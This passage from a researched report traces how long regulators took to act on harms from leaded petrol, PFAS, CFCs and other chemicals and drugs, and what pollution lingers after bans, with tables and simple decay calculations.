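That rule did nothing about the petrol in older cars. Lead could also have returned if somebody had invented a converter that did not need platinum. The Oxford Lead Symposium gives this as a reason the EPA issued a second rule, which cut the lead in petrol step by step on health grounds. The Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule five to four, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

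The phase-out then provided further evidence, as the average blood lead of Americans fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in petrol lead. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within months, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, but small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

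McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much IQ Americans had lost to childhood lead exposure. National surveys have measured blood lead only since 1976. For people born earlier, they inferred childhood levels from the amount of lead in petrol, which closely tracks blood lead in the years with data on both. They then used earlier studies of how IQ falls as blood lead rises to estimate a total loss of 824 million IQ points among everyone alive in 2015, or about 2.6 per person. More than 170 million of those people had had high lead levels in early childhood.

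The total covers lead from all sources, including paint and water pipes, so petrol accounts for only part of it. The estimate is least certain for the oldest people, because nobody tested their blood when they were children. Losses also varied widely by birth year. People born in the late 1960s, when leaded petrol use was near its peak, lost about six IQ points on average.

The control lag for leaded petrol was about 45 years, measured from the first public warnings in 1924 to the first lasting national limits in the early 1970s. During that time, leaded petrol spread to nearly every country. Japan was the first country to regulate the additive, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, and West Germany capped lead in petrol from 1972. Measuring to the first limit anywhere would give a lag of zero, because New York City banned leaded petrol in 1924, but the city dropped its ban after a few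 years.

### PFAS in blood and in company files

PFAS contain bonds between carbon and fluorine, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry. The chemicals repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers put them in carpets, pans, food wrappers and fire-fighting foam. In *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Halleux (2026) explains that the same bonds keep PFAS from breaking down in the environment. Most PFAS either persist or turn into other PFAS that do. They escape from factories, from products in use and from waste. Many dissolve in water and travel with it, and farmers spread others on fields in contaminated sewage sludge. Researchers have found PFAS in city rain and in the Arctic, and a European survey found them in every young person it tested.

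The first sign that PFAS were in people came in 1968. Donald Taves, a toxicologist at the University of Rochester, found more fluoride in blood serum after burning it to ash than the usual test detected beforehand, so some of the fluorine had to be bound in organic molecules. In 1976 he, Warren Guy and Wallace Brey reported organic fluorine in plasma from blood banks in five cities. They suggested that it came from a commercial compound similar to PFOA, one of the PFAS.

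Guy and Taves had asked the chemical company 3M, while working on that paper, whether its fabric protector Scotchgard might be the source. Internal documents released in later lawsuits show that 3M pleaded ignorance, and that its own chemists identified PFOS in the blood of the general public before the decade ended. In 1978 3M had to stop a planned 90-day experiment on monkeys after 20 days because every animal on PFOS had died. The doses were far above anything people took in, but the result was a strong reason to study the effects of lower doses. 3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was widespread in human blood.

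DuPont, which bought PFOA from 3M to make Teflon, learned in 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. By 1984 it had also found PFOA in tap water near its West Virginia plant. It reported neither finding to the EPA, although American law requires companies to report evidence of substantial risk. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the agency's case, without admitting liability.

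In May 2000 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, and the EPA said publicly that the chemical might pose a long-term risk to health and the environment. The next year John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan reported PFOS in wildlife around the world, including polar bears, seals and albatrosses living far from any factory. This showed how far PFOS had travelled, but not that the animals were ill. Good evidence that PFOA was linked to illness in people came from a lawsuit over PFOA in West Virginia drinking water. The settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 residents, and by 2012 a panel of three epidemiologists had found a probable link to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

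In 2002 the EPA required companies to notify it before they resumed production of PFOS, but this did not limit production. The European Union restricted PFOS in 2006. The control lag was therefore fairly short, at six years, if counted from the public warning of 2000, but 28 years if counted from the monkey experiment. A regulator in 1990 who read only published papers would have seen some unexplained fluorine in blood and little reason to worry about it.

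### PFAS rules at the end of 2026

In 2009 PFOS became the first of these chemicals listed under the Stockholm Convention, the global treaty on persistent pollutants. The parties restricted it but allowed many exemptions. They added PFOA in 2019, the related compound PFHxS in 2022 and a group of compounds with longer carbon chains in 2025. *PFAS* (2026), by the French campaign group Générations Futures, reports that a new EU regulation has now added these longer-chain compounds to the EU's own list of persistent pollutants.

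Since January 2026, the European Union has also limited drinking water to 0.1 micrograms per litre of 20 listed PFAS combined, though member states may choose a limit on total PFAS instead. Limits for food packaging followed in August. In 2024 the United States set stricter drinking water limits of 0.004 micrograms per litre each for PFOA and PFOS, and somewhat looser limits for several other PFAS. In May 2025 the EPA said that it would keep the PFOA and PFOS limits but give water suppliers until 2031 to comply, and that it intended to withdraw the rest. Several states, including Maine and California, have banned PFAS in some products.

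Halleux writes that when regulators restrict one PFAS, manufacturers usually replace it with another about which less is known. The EPA lists more than 21,000 PFAS, but health data exist for fewer than 50. For this reason, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting more than 10,000 as a group.

They announced their intention in July 2021 and submitted the proposal in January 2023 to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which assesses such proposals for the EU. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that the second of ECHA's two committees adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the announcement. Both committees support a restriction. The European Commission now has to draft the law, which is expected early in 2027 according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Then countries with at least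 65% of the EU's population have to approve it, and the European Parliament and the Council can still object. The proposal would end most uses after 18 months but allow some of them up to 12 more years, so a few could continue until about 2040.

### Whether the EU is slow in general

The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a campaign group that wants stricter chemical laws, says the delay is typical. For a 2022 report, summarised in *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe*, it followed 1,109 chemical files through the EU's two main chemical laws. Discussing what to do about a chemical took a median of one year and eight months. Adopting the measure took another five years and seven months or nine years and three months, depending on the legal route. The total is roughly seven to eleven years, not counting the time needed to establish that the chemical is hazardous, which the group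 puts at 12 years.

The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) blames companies for supplying poor data and officials for delaying decisions. It says that 93% of the company files the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had checked lacked important safety data, and that the European Commission normally held up ECHA's recommendations for more than 17 months without explanation. Of 192 files on chemicals in dangerous use, 45% were on hold.

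Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The EEB complains that the EU now adopts 0.9 restrictions a year, compared with 1.9 under the old law, but one modern restriction can cover hundreds or thousands of chemicals. If ECHA prefers to check files that look doubtful, the share of bad files overall will be lower than 93%. The EEB also acknowledges that regulating chemicals in groups is speeding up the process.

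The European Court of Auditors has since confirmed part of the complaint. Its report *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that restricting a PFAS takes five years on average. EU law says a company may not sell a chemical without safety data, but the auditors concluded that this principle has largely remained theory for PFAS. One reason, according to Huppe's *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* (2026), is that most PFAS are not registered under the law, including PTFE, the coating on non-stick pans. Between 2020 and 2025, a third of member states made no specific checks on whether companies obeyed the existing PFAS restrictions. The auditors credit the EU with being among the first to restrict any PFAS, and they did not examine what restrictions cost the economy.

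The Commission's commitments have weakened in one respect. In 2020 it promised to end all non-essential uses of PFAS. In July 2025 it spoke of considering a ban in consumer products and of letting industry continue critical uses where no adequate alternative exists. It said it would make a proposal as soon as possible after ECHA's opinion.

### The case for the people who waited

Both products were useful. Leaded petrol allowed more powerful and efficient engines, and it gave Allied aircraft high-octane fuel in the Second World War. PFAS foams put out fuel fires that water cannot. Abnett, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, lists aircraft and wind turbines among the products that depend on PFAS, and Halleux adds semiconductors and medical devices. A quick ban on all uses would also have done harm, including to patients.

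The early evidence was also weaker than it now appears. In 1925 the known victims were workers who had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, and better ventilation could protect them. Henderson correctly predicted slow poisoning in the streets, but he had no measurements from people there. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* argues that lead has no safe level, but it also says there was no convincing evidence of lower IQ at fairly low exposures until 1979. Taves had found fluorine in blood but no illness. Officials hear many warnings and cannot ban every substance found in blood.

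The lack of evidence is a fair defence of the 1926 committee, which had seven months and said what it did not know, but a much weaker defence of inaction in the following decades. The evidence was still missing largely because the industry ran the research and nobody else did the studies the committee had asked for. Needleman's method needed milk teeth, a chemical test for lead and an IQ test, and a determined group could have tried something similar a generation earlier. With PFAS, the defence applies to regulators before 1998 but hardly to 3M and DuPont, which had findings that the regulators lacked.

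### Four explanations for the delay

*In conclusion*, the final chapter of the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons* volume, blames delay on causes including short political and financial time horizons, vested interests and demands for very strong proof. It also argues that lead in petrol, asbestos and CFCs did damage for longer because each had a near-monopoly of its market, which discouraged work on alternatives. Four narrower explanations are easier to check against the cases: who has to prove what, who holds the evidence, whether a substitute exists, and how many producers have to change. The table compares the two slow cases, lead in petrol and PFAS, with two faster ones.

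| Case | From public warning to first lasting limit | Who held the main evidence | Substitute | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | About 45 years | Industry laboratory until the 1960s | Ethanol; more costly refining | Very few |
| PFOS | 6 years, but 28 from the company's monkey experiment | The manufacturer until 1998 | Mostly other PFAS | Few, with 3M the largest |
| CFCs in spray cans | 4 years | University and government scientists | Other propellants; pumps | Few |
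| Diclofenac for cattle | 2 years | Independent scientists | Another painkiller, meloxicam | Many |

*The number of producers* explains little by itself. Few companies made the lead additive, but it stayed in use for decades. India banned veterinary diclofenac within two years, even though many firms sold it. Having few producers probably helped the CFC negotiations, but a small group can also organise resistance more easily, and for many years the Ethyl Corporation was the only American seller of the lead additive.

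*A substitute* matters more, but its existence is not enough. Ethanol was available as a substitute for lead in the 1920s, but the Ethyl Corporation could expect only to lose its market if refiners switched to it. Du Pont, by contrast, could expect to sell the replacements for CFCs. A substitute seems to help when the companies that would lose the old product can earn money from the new one. In the case of PFAS, an easy substitute helped the EU restrict PFOS quickly, but had the drawback of keeping the class as a whole on the market.

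Lead damages catalytic converters, so their introduction gave the powerful car industry a reason to want unleaded petrol. But converters don't explain why governments first limited lead. West Germany did so in 1972, well over a decade before converters became common on its roads. In the United States, health concerns and the need to protect converters were both present from the start, so the American case alone cannot show which was decisive.

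*The burden of proof* clearly affected some decisions. Thalidomide is the best comparison, because two countries applied different rules to the same drug at the same time. In the United States, Grünenthal's American partner had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling it, and Frances Kelsey could refuse approval because the data were inadequate. West Germany had no such requirement. In the lead case, the appeals court upheld the American limits only because it accepted a significant risk of harm as sufficient. But the scientists who studied the vultures bore the whole burden of proof and still got a ban in two years, because they could test diclofenac on captive birds. Having to prove harm causes a long delay mainly when proof is slow or expensive. The auditors' findings on PFAS also show that regulators may not get the data they need from companies even when the law puts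 the burden of proof on those companies.

We can't tell from these cases whether the burden of proof or control of the evidence explains why lead and PFAS stayed in use so long. In both histories, critics had to prove harm while the companies ran or hid the relevant research. In both faster cases, outsiders did the decisive work. The kind of harm may also explain the difference, since vultures dropped dead in fields and the ozone hole appeared on maps, while lead lowered each child's IQ by a few points. The table has only four cases, too few to separate four yes-or-no causes that can combine in sixteen ways.

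## What continues after a ban

Harm rarely ends with control, the first binding limit on a product. A ban can work quickly if the substance soon breaks down, as diclofenac does in a cow. But CFCs stay in the air, lead in the soil and mercury in the seabed long after people stop using them, and several of their replacements have caused new problems.

### How slowly a gas leaves the air

Sunlight in the stratosphere breaks up roughly the same fraction of the remaining CFCs every year. If C₀ is the amount in the air when emissions end, the amount t years later is

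C(t) = C₀ · exp(−t/τ)

where τ is the average lifetime of a molecule. CFC-11, the CCl₃F that Lovelock measured, has a lifetime of about 52 years. For CFC-12, the other main CFC, it is about 100 years. Fifty years after the last emission, the shares still in the air are

CFC-11: exp(−50/52) ≈ 0.38

CFC-12: exp(−50/100) ≈ 0.61

The table compares them with HFC-134a, a later refrigerant with a lifetime of about 14 years.

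| Years after emissions end | CFC-11 | CFC-12 | HFC-134a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 90% | 49% |
| 25 | 62% | 78% | 17% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% | 3% |
| 100 | 15% | 37% | Under 0.1% |

The ozone layer can recover before all the CFCs in the air are gone, because scientists usually define recovery as a return to the ozone levels of 1980, when the air already contained a good deal of them.

### Stocks in equipment, soil and mud

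The equation assumes that emissions stop completely, but a ban on production does not empty the refrigerators and foam that people already own. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) mentions building insulation and landfills as places where the banned chemicals persist. Specialists call such stocks banks. If a bank holds an amount B₀ at the start and loses a fraction f of its contents each year, the amount in the air becomes

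C(t) = C₀ · exp(−t/τ) + B₀ · [f / (f − 1/τ)] · [exp(−t/τ) − exp(−ft)]

Suppose old foam and equipment hold a quarter as much CFC-11 as the air does, and leak 3% of it each year. After 50 years, the air still has 49% of its original amount, compared with 38% without these leaks. It reaches 38% about 16 years later.

Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that leaks from the existing banks would delay the recovery of Antarctic ozone by about six years. People can collect and destroy these banks, unlike gas already in the atmosphere, but they have to find them first. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the ozone treaty's fund is helping 127 developing countries draw up inventories of used and unwanted chemicals.

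Metals are worse in this respect because they never break down. The discharge of mercury at Minamata ended in 1968, but the mud in the bay still held enough to contaminate fish. Between 1977 and 1990 the authorities dredged or buried about 1.5 million cubic metres of this mud. Nets across the mouth of the bay kept contaminated fish from swimming out until 1997, 29 years after the discharge ended.

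Lead from petrol settled on streets and soil, and wind and traffic still stir it up. Britain stopped general sales of leaded petrol at the end of 1999. In 2021 Eléonore Resongles and colleagues compared the lead isotopes in London's air with those in the old fuel and concluded that up to 40% of the lead in airborne particles came from petrol burned decades earlier. That share is of a far smaller total than when leaded petrol was in general use.

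### When the ozone layer should recover

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports the projections from the 2022 assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic is expected to recover last because its winter clouds make chlorine much more destructive, so chlorine levels have to fall further before the ozone recovers.

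The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and NASA monitor the ozone layer together, and in November 2026 their scientists still expected it to recover later this century. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reports that WMO has released the Executive Summary of the next edition and that the full report is due at the end of 2026.

Earlier forecasts underestimated how long the chlorine would take to clear. Researchers add up the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, and calculate when the total will fall to its 1980 level. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the 2006 assessment put that date at 2049 and the 2022 assessment put it at 2066, so recovery was no closer in 2022 than in 2006. Part of the change came from revised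 estimates of the gases' lifetimes and of past emissions. The rest came from actual emissions that nobody had expected, including leaks from old equipment.

This 2066 date refers to chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes and is separate from the Antarctic date above, which falls in the same year. Ozone at those latitudes should recover about 25 years sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

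### A small hole and then a large one

In 2025 the Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. It covered 18.7 million square kilometres on average between 7 September and 13 October, and it closed on 1 December, the earliest date since 2019. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average of 25 million square kilometres over the same weeks (NOAA, 2026), a third more than in 2025.

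The chemicals cannot explain a jump like that, since their concentration changes by only a per cent or so in a year. The difference came mainly from the polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps the Antarctic air cold. In August 2025 the vortex was weaker than normal, which kept the air warmer. In August and September 2026 the large weather systems that normally disturb it were unusually weak, so the cold area grew. The 2026 hole was wide but fairly shallow (NASA, *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, 2026). Air movement is also the main source of variation in total ozone outside the Antarctic over periods shorter than a year (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, *Stratospheric Ozone*, 2026).

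Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that with the chemical levels of 2000, the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (very roughly 3.5 million square kilometres) larger. The difference between 2025 and 2026 was 6.3 million square kilometres. The reduction from a quarter of a century of falling chemical levels is therefore smaller than the change from one spring to the next, and someone who looked only at those two years would conclude that the treaty was failing.

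How long would it take to see the trend in the yearly areas alone? Suppose the weather scatters them around the trend with a standard deviation σ of 4 million square kilometres. After n years, the uncertainty in a fitted trend is about σ√(12/n³) per year. The real trend b is about 3.5 million square kilometres in 26 years, or 0.135 million a year. For the same 5% significance and 80% power as in the drug studies, b has to be 2.8 times the uncertainty:

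n = [12 × (2.8 × 4 / 0.135)²]^(1/3) ≈ 44 years

Starting from 2000, that would mean waiting until the 2040s. Researchers can detect healing sooner if they choose the right month and account for the weather. In 2016 Susan Solomon and colleagues reported the first signs of healing in September, when the hole is forming and chemistry affects its size more than in October. They also compared the measurements with a model that included the actual winds and volcanic eruptions. The hole had reached a record size in October 2015, after the Calbuco volcano erupted in Chile, so a simple October trend would have hidden the improvement.

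Measurements of the chemicals fluctuate much less. Since their peak around 2000, the ozone-destroying substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. This is good evidence that the treaty works, whatever the size of the hole in a particular year.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The same measurements revealed that somebody was breaking the treaty. Production of CFC-11 was supposed to have ended everywhere by 2010. Researchers can check this because emissions E must equal the change in the amount in the air plus the amount that sunlight removes:

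E = dC/dt + C/τ

In 2012 the air contained about 235 parts per trillion of CFC-11. Given the gas's atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, that concentration would have fallen by about 4.5 parts per trillion a year if emissions had stopped. It was falling by about 2, and leaks from old foam and equipment could account for the difference. The decline then slowed to about 1 part per trillion a year, although leaks should have decreased as the stock of old foam and equipment shrank.

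In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions after 2012 were about a quarter higher than the average for the previous ten years. They first had to consider whether the winds had changed, since slower transport into the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down, would also slow the decline in its concentration. Their models suggested that winds could explain only part of the slowdown. The difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north, and at Mauna Loa in Hawaii the air richest in CFC-11 also carried other pollutants typical of eastern Asia.

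Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Matthew Rigby and colleagues then combined wind models with measurements from stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are often downwind of China. They found in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody has confidently located the rest, because few stations elsewhere could have detected it.

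The Chinese government stepped up its inspections, and global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the rise. The extra emissions began about five years before publication, and the problem was largely over less than two years after it. But the foam remains, and Montzka's team estimated in 2021 that the unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11, which will leak for decades. The range is wide because atmospheric measurements show only how much gas has escaped, and estimates of how much is still in the foam depend on guesses about how quickly it leaks.

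### Fewer instruments to watch with

WMO warned in September 2026 that the number of ground stations tracking the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Satellites cover much more of the globe, but they drift and wear out, so researchers check them against ground stations. Bad data from a single ground station helped delay NASA's discovery of the ozone hole, and with fewer stations, one faulty instrument matters more. NASA's Aura satellite is also nearing its planned end. One of its instruments measures chlorine compounds at different heights, which helps scientists distinguish chemical ozone loss from the effects of wind.

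A separate network of stations samples CFCs and similar gases, but it has never covered the whole world. The Montreal Protocol's member governments discussed adding stations in November 2026, particularly in the Global South. They could not agree on matters such as arrangements for host countries, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that they made no decision. If someone started making CFC-11 far upwind of any station, the global average would still show it after a few years, but investigators would have much more trouble finding the factory.

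A shorter record would also make a stalled recovery harder to notice. By the calculation above, a delay of a few years in a trend that takes decades to establish would go undetected for a long time, and governments might blame the weather when the cause was an emission they could have stopped.

### MTBE in groundwater

In 1979 American refiners began adding MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) to petrol in place of lead to prevent engine knocking. MTBE also contains oxygen, which helps fuel burn more completely, and a 1990 law greatly increased its use by requiring oxygen in petrol sold in smoggy American cities.

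Petrol often leaks from underground tanks. Most of its ingredients dissolve poorly in water and cling to soil, and bacteria eat many of them. MTBE dissolves easily, hardly sticks to soil and breaks down slowly, so it travels further and faster than the rest of the spill. A few tens of micrograms per litre are enough to make water taste and smell of solvent.

Rockaway, New Jersey, found MTBE in its wells as early as 1980. In 1986 officials in Maine who had studied several leaks recommended that refiners stop using it or that stations store it in double-walled tanks. In 1990 Congress passed a law that expanded the market for MTBE. In 1996 Santa Monica had to close wells that supplied about half of its water. California ended the use of MTBE in petrol at the end of 2003, and most American refiners stopped in 2006, largely replacing it with ethanol. Santa Monica's main well field did not return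 to use until about 2010, after the city built a plant to clean the water.

MTBE clearly spoiled wells, but the evidence that it made people ill is weak. High doses cause tumours in rats and mice, but people usually refuse to drink the water at concentrations far too low to deliver such doses. MTBE was still a great improvement on lead.

### HFCs and the climate

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses. They contain no chlorine, so they barely affect the ozone layer, but they trap heat. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The heat-trapping effect is among the most certain findings in climate science, because chemists can measure in a laboratory which infrared wavelengths the gas absorbs.

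Scientists knew around 1990 that HFCs would warm the climate, so HFCs are not an example of an unmodelled pathway. CFC-12 is a several times stronger greenhouse gas than HFC-134a, which often replaced it, so the switch at first helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. HFCs became a problem because their use grew as hundreds of millions of people bought air conditioners.

In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, an agreement to reduce HFCs step by step. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5 °C of warming by 2100. That estimate is less certain than the warming effect of HFCs, because it depends on how much HFC the world would have used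 without the agreement. HFC-134a also has a short lifetime, so only 3% would remain 50 years after emissions ended, as the first table shows.

One of these gases, HFC-23, is mainly an unwanted by-product of making another refrigerant, and it lasts more than two centuries. Measurements in the air imply much higher emissions than countries report. EIA criticizes this discrepancy in *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, and the treaty's own scientific panels confirm it. In November 2026 governments responded by encouraging each other to share measurements voluntarily and asking for more analysis. The discrepancy resembles the early evidence on CFC-11, but it has not yet led to a comparable search for the sources.

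### Trifluoroacetic acid from the newest refrigerants

To protect the climate, manufacturers developed refrigerants that break down within days or weeks. The best known, HFO-1234yf, is now common in car air conditioners. Almost every molecule turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes out of the air. Only roughly 7–20% of HFC-134a molecules form TFA.

TFA dissolves in water, and no known natural process breaks it down at a significant rate. If a substance is emitted at a constant rate E and has a lifetime τ, the amount in the environment levels off at E × τ. For HFC-134a that is 14 years' worth of emissions, but TFA lasts so long that its total keeps rising. Chemists have found increasing amounts in rain, groundwater and plants. Some of it comes from pesticides and medicines, and the share due to refrigerants varies from place to place.

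It is much less certain whether TFA is doing harm. Germany's environment agency set a health-based guide value of 60 micrograms per litre for drinking water in 2020, and most measurements are far below it. The scientific panel that advises the Montreal Protocol on environmental effects has so far considered the risk from refrigerants very small. However, Germany has proposed that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, after some rabbits exposed to high doses had malformed offspring. Hans Peter Arp and colleagues argued in 2024 that a substance that accumulates irreversibly deserves action before anyone demonstrates damage, because nobody could remove it afterwards.

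TFA is a PFAS under the widely used OECD definition, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that nearly a third of the gases controlled under the Montreal Protocol can also count as PFAS. A single ban on all PFAS would remove some refrigerants that governments adopted to protect the ozone layer or the climate.

### Leaks from chemical factories

The Protocol limits ozone-destroying chemicals that people release, but it exempts feedstocks such as carbon tetrachloride, which factories use up to make other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% of these feedstocks would escape and that their use would decline.

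Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that both assumptions were wrong. About 3.6% of feedstock escapes, 7.2 times the assumed rate, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) quotes the study's finding that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If the mix of chemicals had stayed the same, emissions in 2024 would be about 19 times (7.2 × 2.63) what someone in 2000 would have calculated from that year's use and the assumed leak rate.

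Some of the growth comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs. In Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, Luke Western, one of the researchers, compares this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels.

The team projected emissions to 2100 under different leak rates. If leaks continue at 3.6%, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes recovers about seven years late (range 6 to 11). SciTechDaily gives the recovery dates as 2073 at the present rate, 2066 if leaks fall to 0.5%, and 2065 if they stop. These dates are based on the amount of chlorine and bromine, so they are later than the 2040 forecast for ozone itself. Cutting leaks to 0.5%, the rate negotiators originally assumed, would therefore gain almost as much as banning feedstocks outright.

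It is well established that these chemicals are leaking and that their chlorine does damage. The length of the delay is a projection that depends on how much feedstock factories will use later in the century. Feedstocks are also an underestimated route, since the negotiators considered leaks from them but thought they were small. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that governments discussed the exemption in November 2025, but the group working on it could not agree.

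### Satellites that burn up

Operators usually dispose of satellites in low orbits by letting them fall into the atmosphere and burn. This keeps orbits clear of debris, and engineers try to make sure no large pieces survive to hit anyone on the ground. But much of a satellite is aluminium, which burns to tiny particles of aluminium oxide that can drift down into the ozone layer.

In 2023 Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported, using measurements from a high-flying research aircraft, that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles in the stratosphere contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. In a 2024 modelling study, José Ferreira and colleagues estimated that a typical 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminium oxide when it burns up on re-entry, and that this may take up to 30 years to sink to the height of the ozone layer. If that is right, much of the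 metal from today's satellites will reach the ozone layer after 2050, and stopping re-entries then would not prevent it.

The effect on ozone is the least certain of those described here. Laboratory work suggests that chlorine compounds can react on aluminium oxide much as they do on polar cloud particles. But the metal Murphy's team found was inside droplets of acid, where it may behave differently from a bare surface. Nobody has yet measured ozone loss caused by satellites, and ozone varies so much with the weather that a small loss could go unnoticed for decades.

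## What the recorded lags add up to

Unlike the burning satellites, the older cases have dates for most of the important events. The table lists these cases in order of deployment. If a product caused more than one kind of harm, its row names the one the dates refer to. A dash marks a missing date or lag. The table omits MTBE and HFCs because assessors had considered their routes to harm beforehand.

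| Case | Deployment | First warning | Detection | Attribution | Control | Detection lag (years) | Control lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: asbestosis | 1879 | 1898 | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 (Britain) | 19 | 33 |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma | 1879 | 1960 | 1960 | 1960 | 1993 (Netherlands) | 81 | 33 at most |
| Leaded petrol: lower IQ | 1923 | 1924 | 1979 | About 1980 | Early 1970s | 56 | About 45 |
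| CFCs: ozone loss | Early 1930s | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | 1978 (US) | Over 50 | 4 |
| Minamata mercury | 1932 | 1956 | 1956 | 1956 | None clear | 24 | – |
| PFOS | 1940s | 2000 | – | – | 2006 (EU) | – | 6 |
| DES: cancer in daughters | 1940s | 1971 | 1971 | 1971 | Official advice only | About 25 | – |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961 | 1961 | Company withdrew it | 4 | – |
| 6PPD and coho salmon | 1960s | 2020 | 1990s | 2020 | None yet | About 30 | – |
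| Arsenic in tube wells | 1970s | 1983 | 1994 | 1994 | None clear | About 20 | – |
| Diclofenac and vultures | 1994 | 2004 | 1996 | 2004 | 2006 (India) | 2 | 2 |
| Rofecoxib | 1999 | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | Company withdrew it | 1 | – |

Eleven rows have a detection lag, with a median of 24 years and a range of 1 to 81. Only six have a control lag, ranging from 2 to about 45 years. The median control lag is about 20 years, but no case is close to it, because three lags are six years or less and three are about 33 or more. These figures describe only the chosen cases.

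The median control lag is especially sensitive to how a few cases are counted. It would drop from about 20 years to 5 if the 1959 order at Minamata and the FDA's 1971 advice on DES both counted as binding limits on the harm. For mesothelioma, other countries may have acted before the Dutch ban, which would shorten that lag too. On the other hand, the median excludes lags that are still running, such as the one for 6PPD, which began in 2020.

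These products were in use without limits for longer than either lag alone suggests. In the six cases with a control date, the time from deployment to the first limit ranged from 12 years for diclofenac to as much as 114 years for asbestos and mesothelioma, with a median of about 50 years.

Other published totals use a later endpoint. Hocherman and colleagues cite United Nations figures for the time from the first scientific publication to global action, which was 55 to 58 years for mercury, DDT and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, a class of persistent industrial chemicals), up to a century for climate change, and 13 years for ozone. Countries also act at different times. New Zealand began to cut the lead in its petrol in 1986, 14 years after the first American regulatory moves, and finished in 1996, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*.

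### Withdrawn drugs

A dozen hand-picked histories cannot show what is typical. Drugs offer a much larger sample, because regulators record when a medicine goes on sale and when it leaves the market. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists and textbooks for prescription medicines withdrawn in at least one country because of a suspected harm. For each of the 462 they found, they looked for the earliest published report of that harm. The table gives medians in years, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in brackets.

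| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The first interval resembles a detection lag, except that it ends only when somebody has already connected the reaction to the drug. The second resembles a control lag, but it includes voluntary withdrawals. The medians in a column do not add up because the median waits in different rows usually belong to different drugs.

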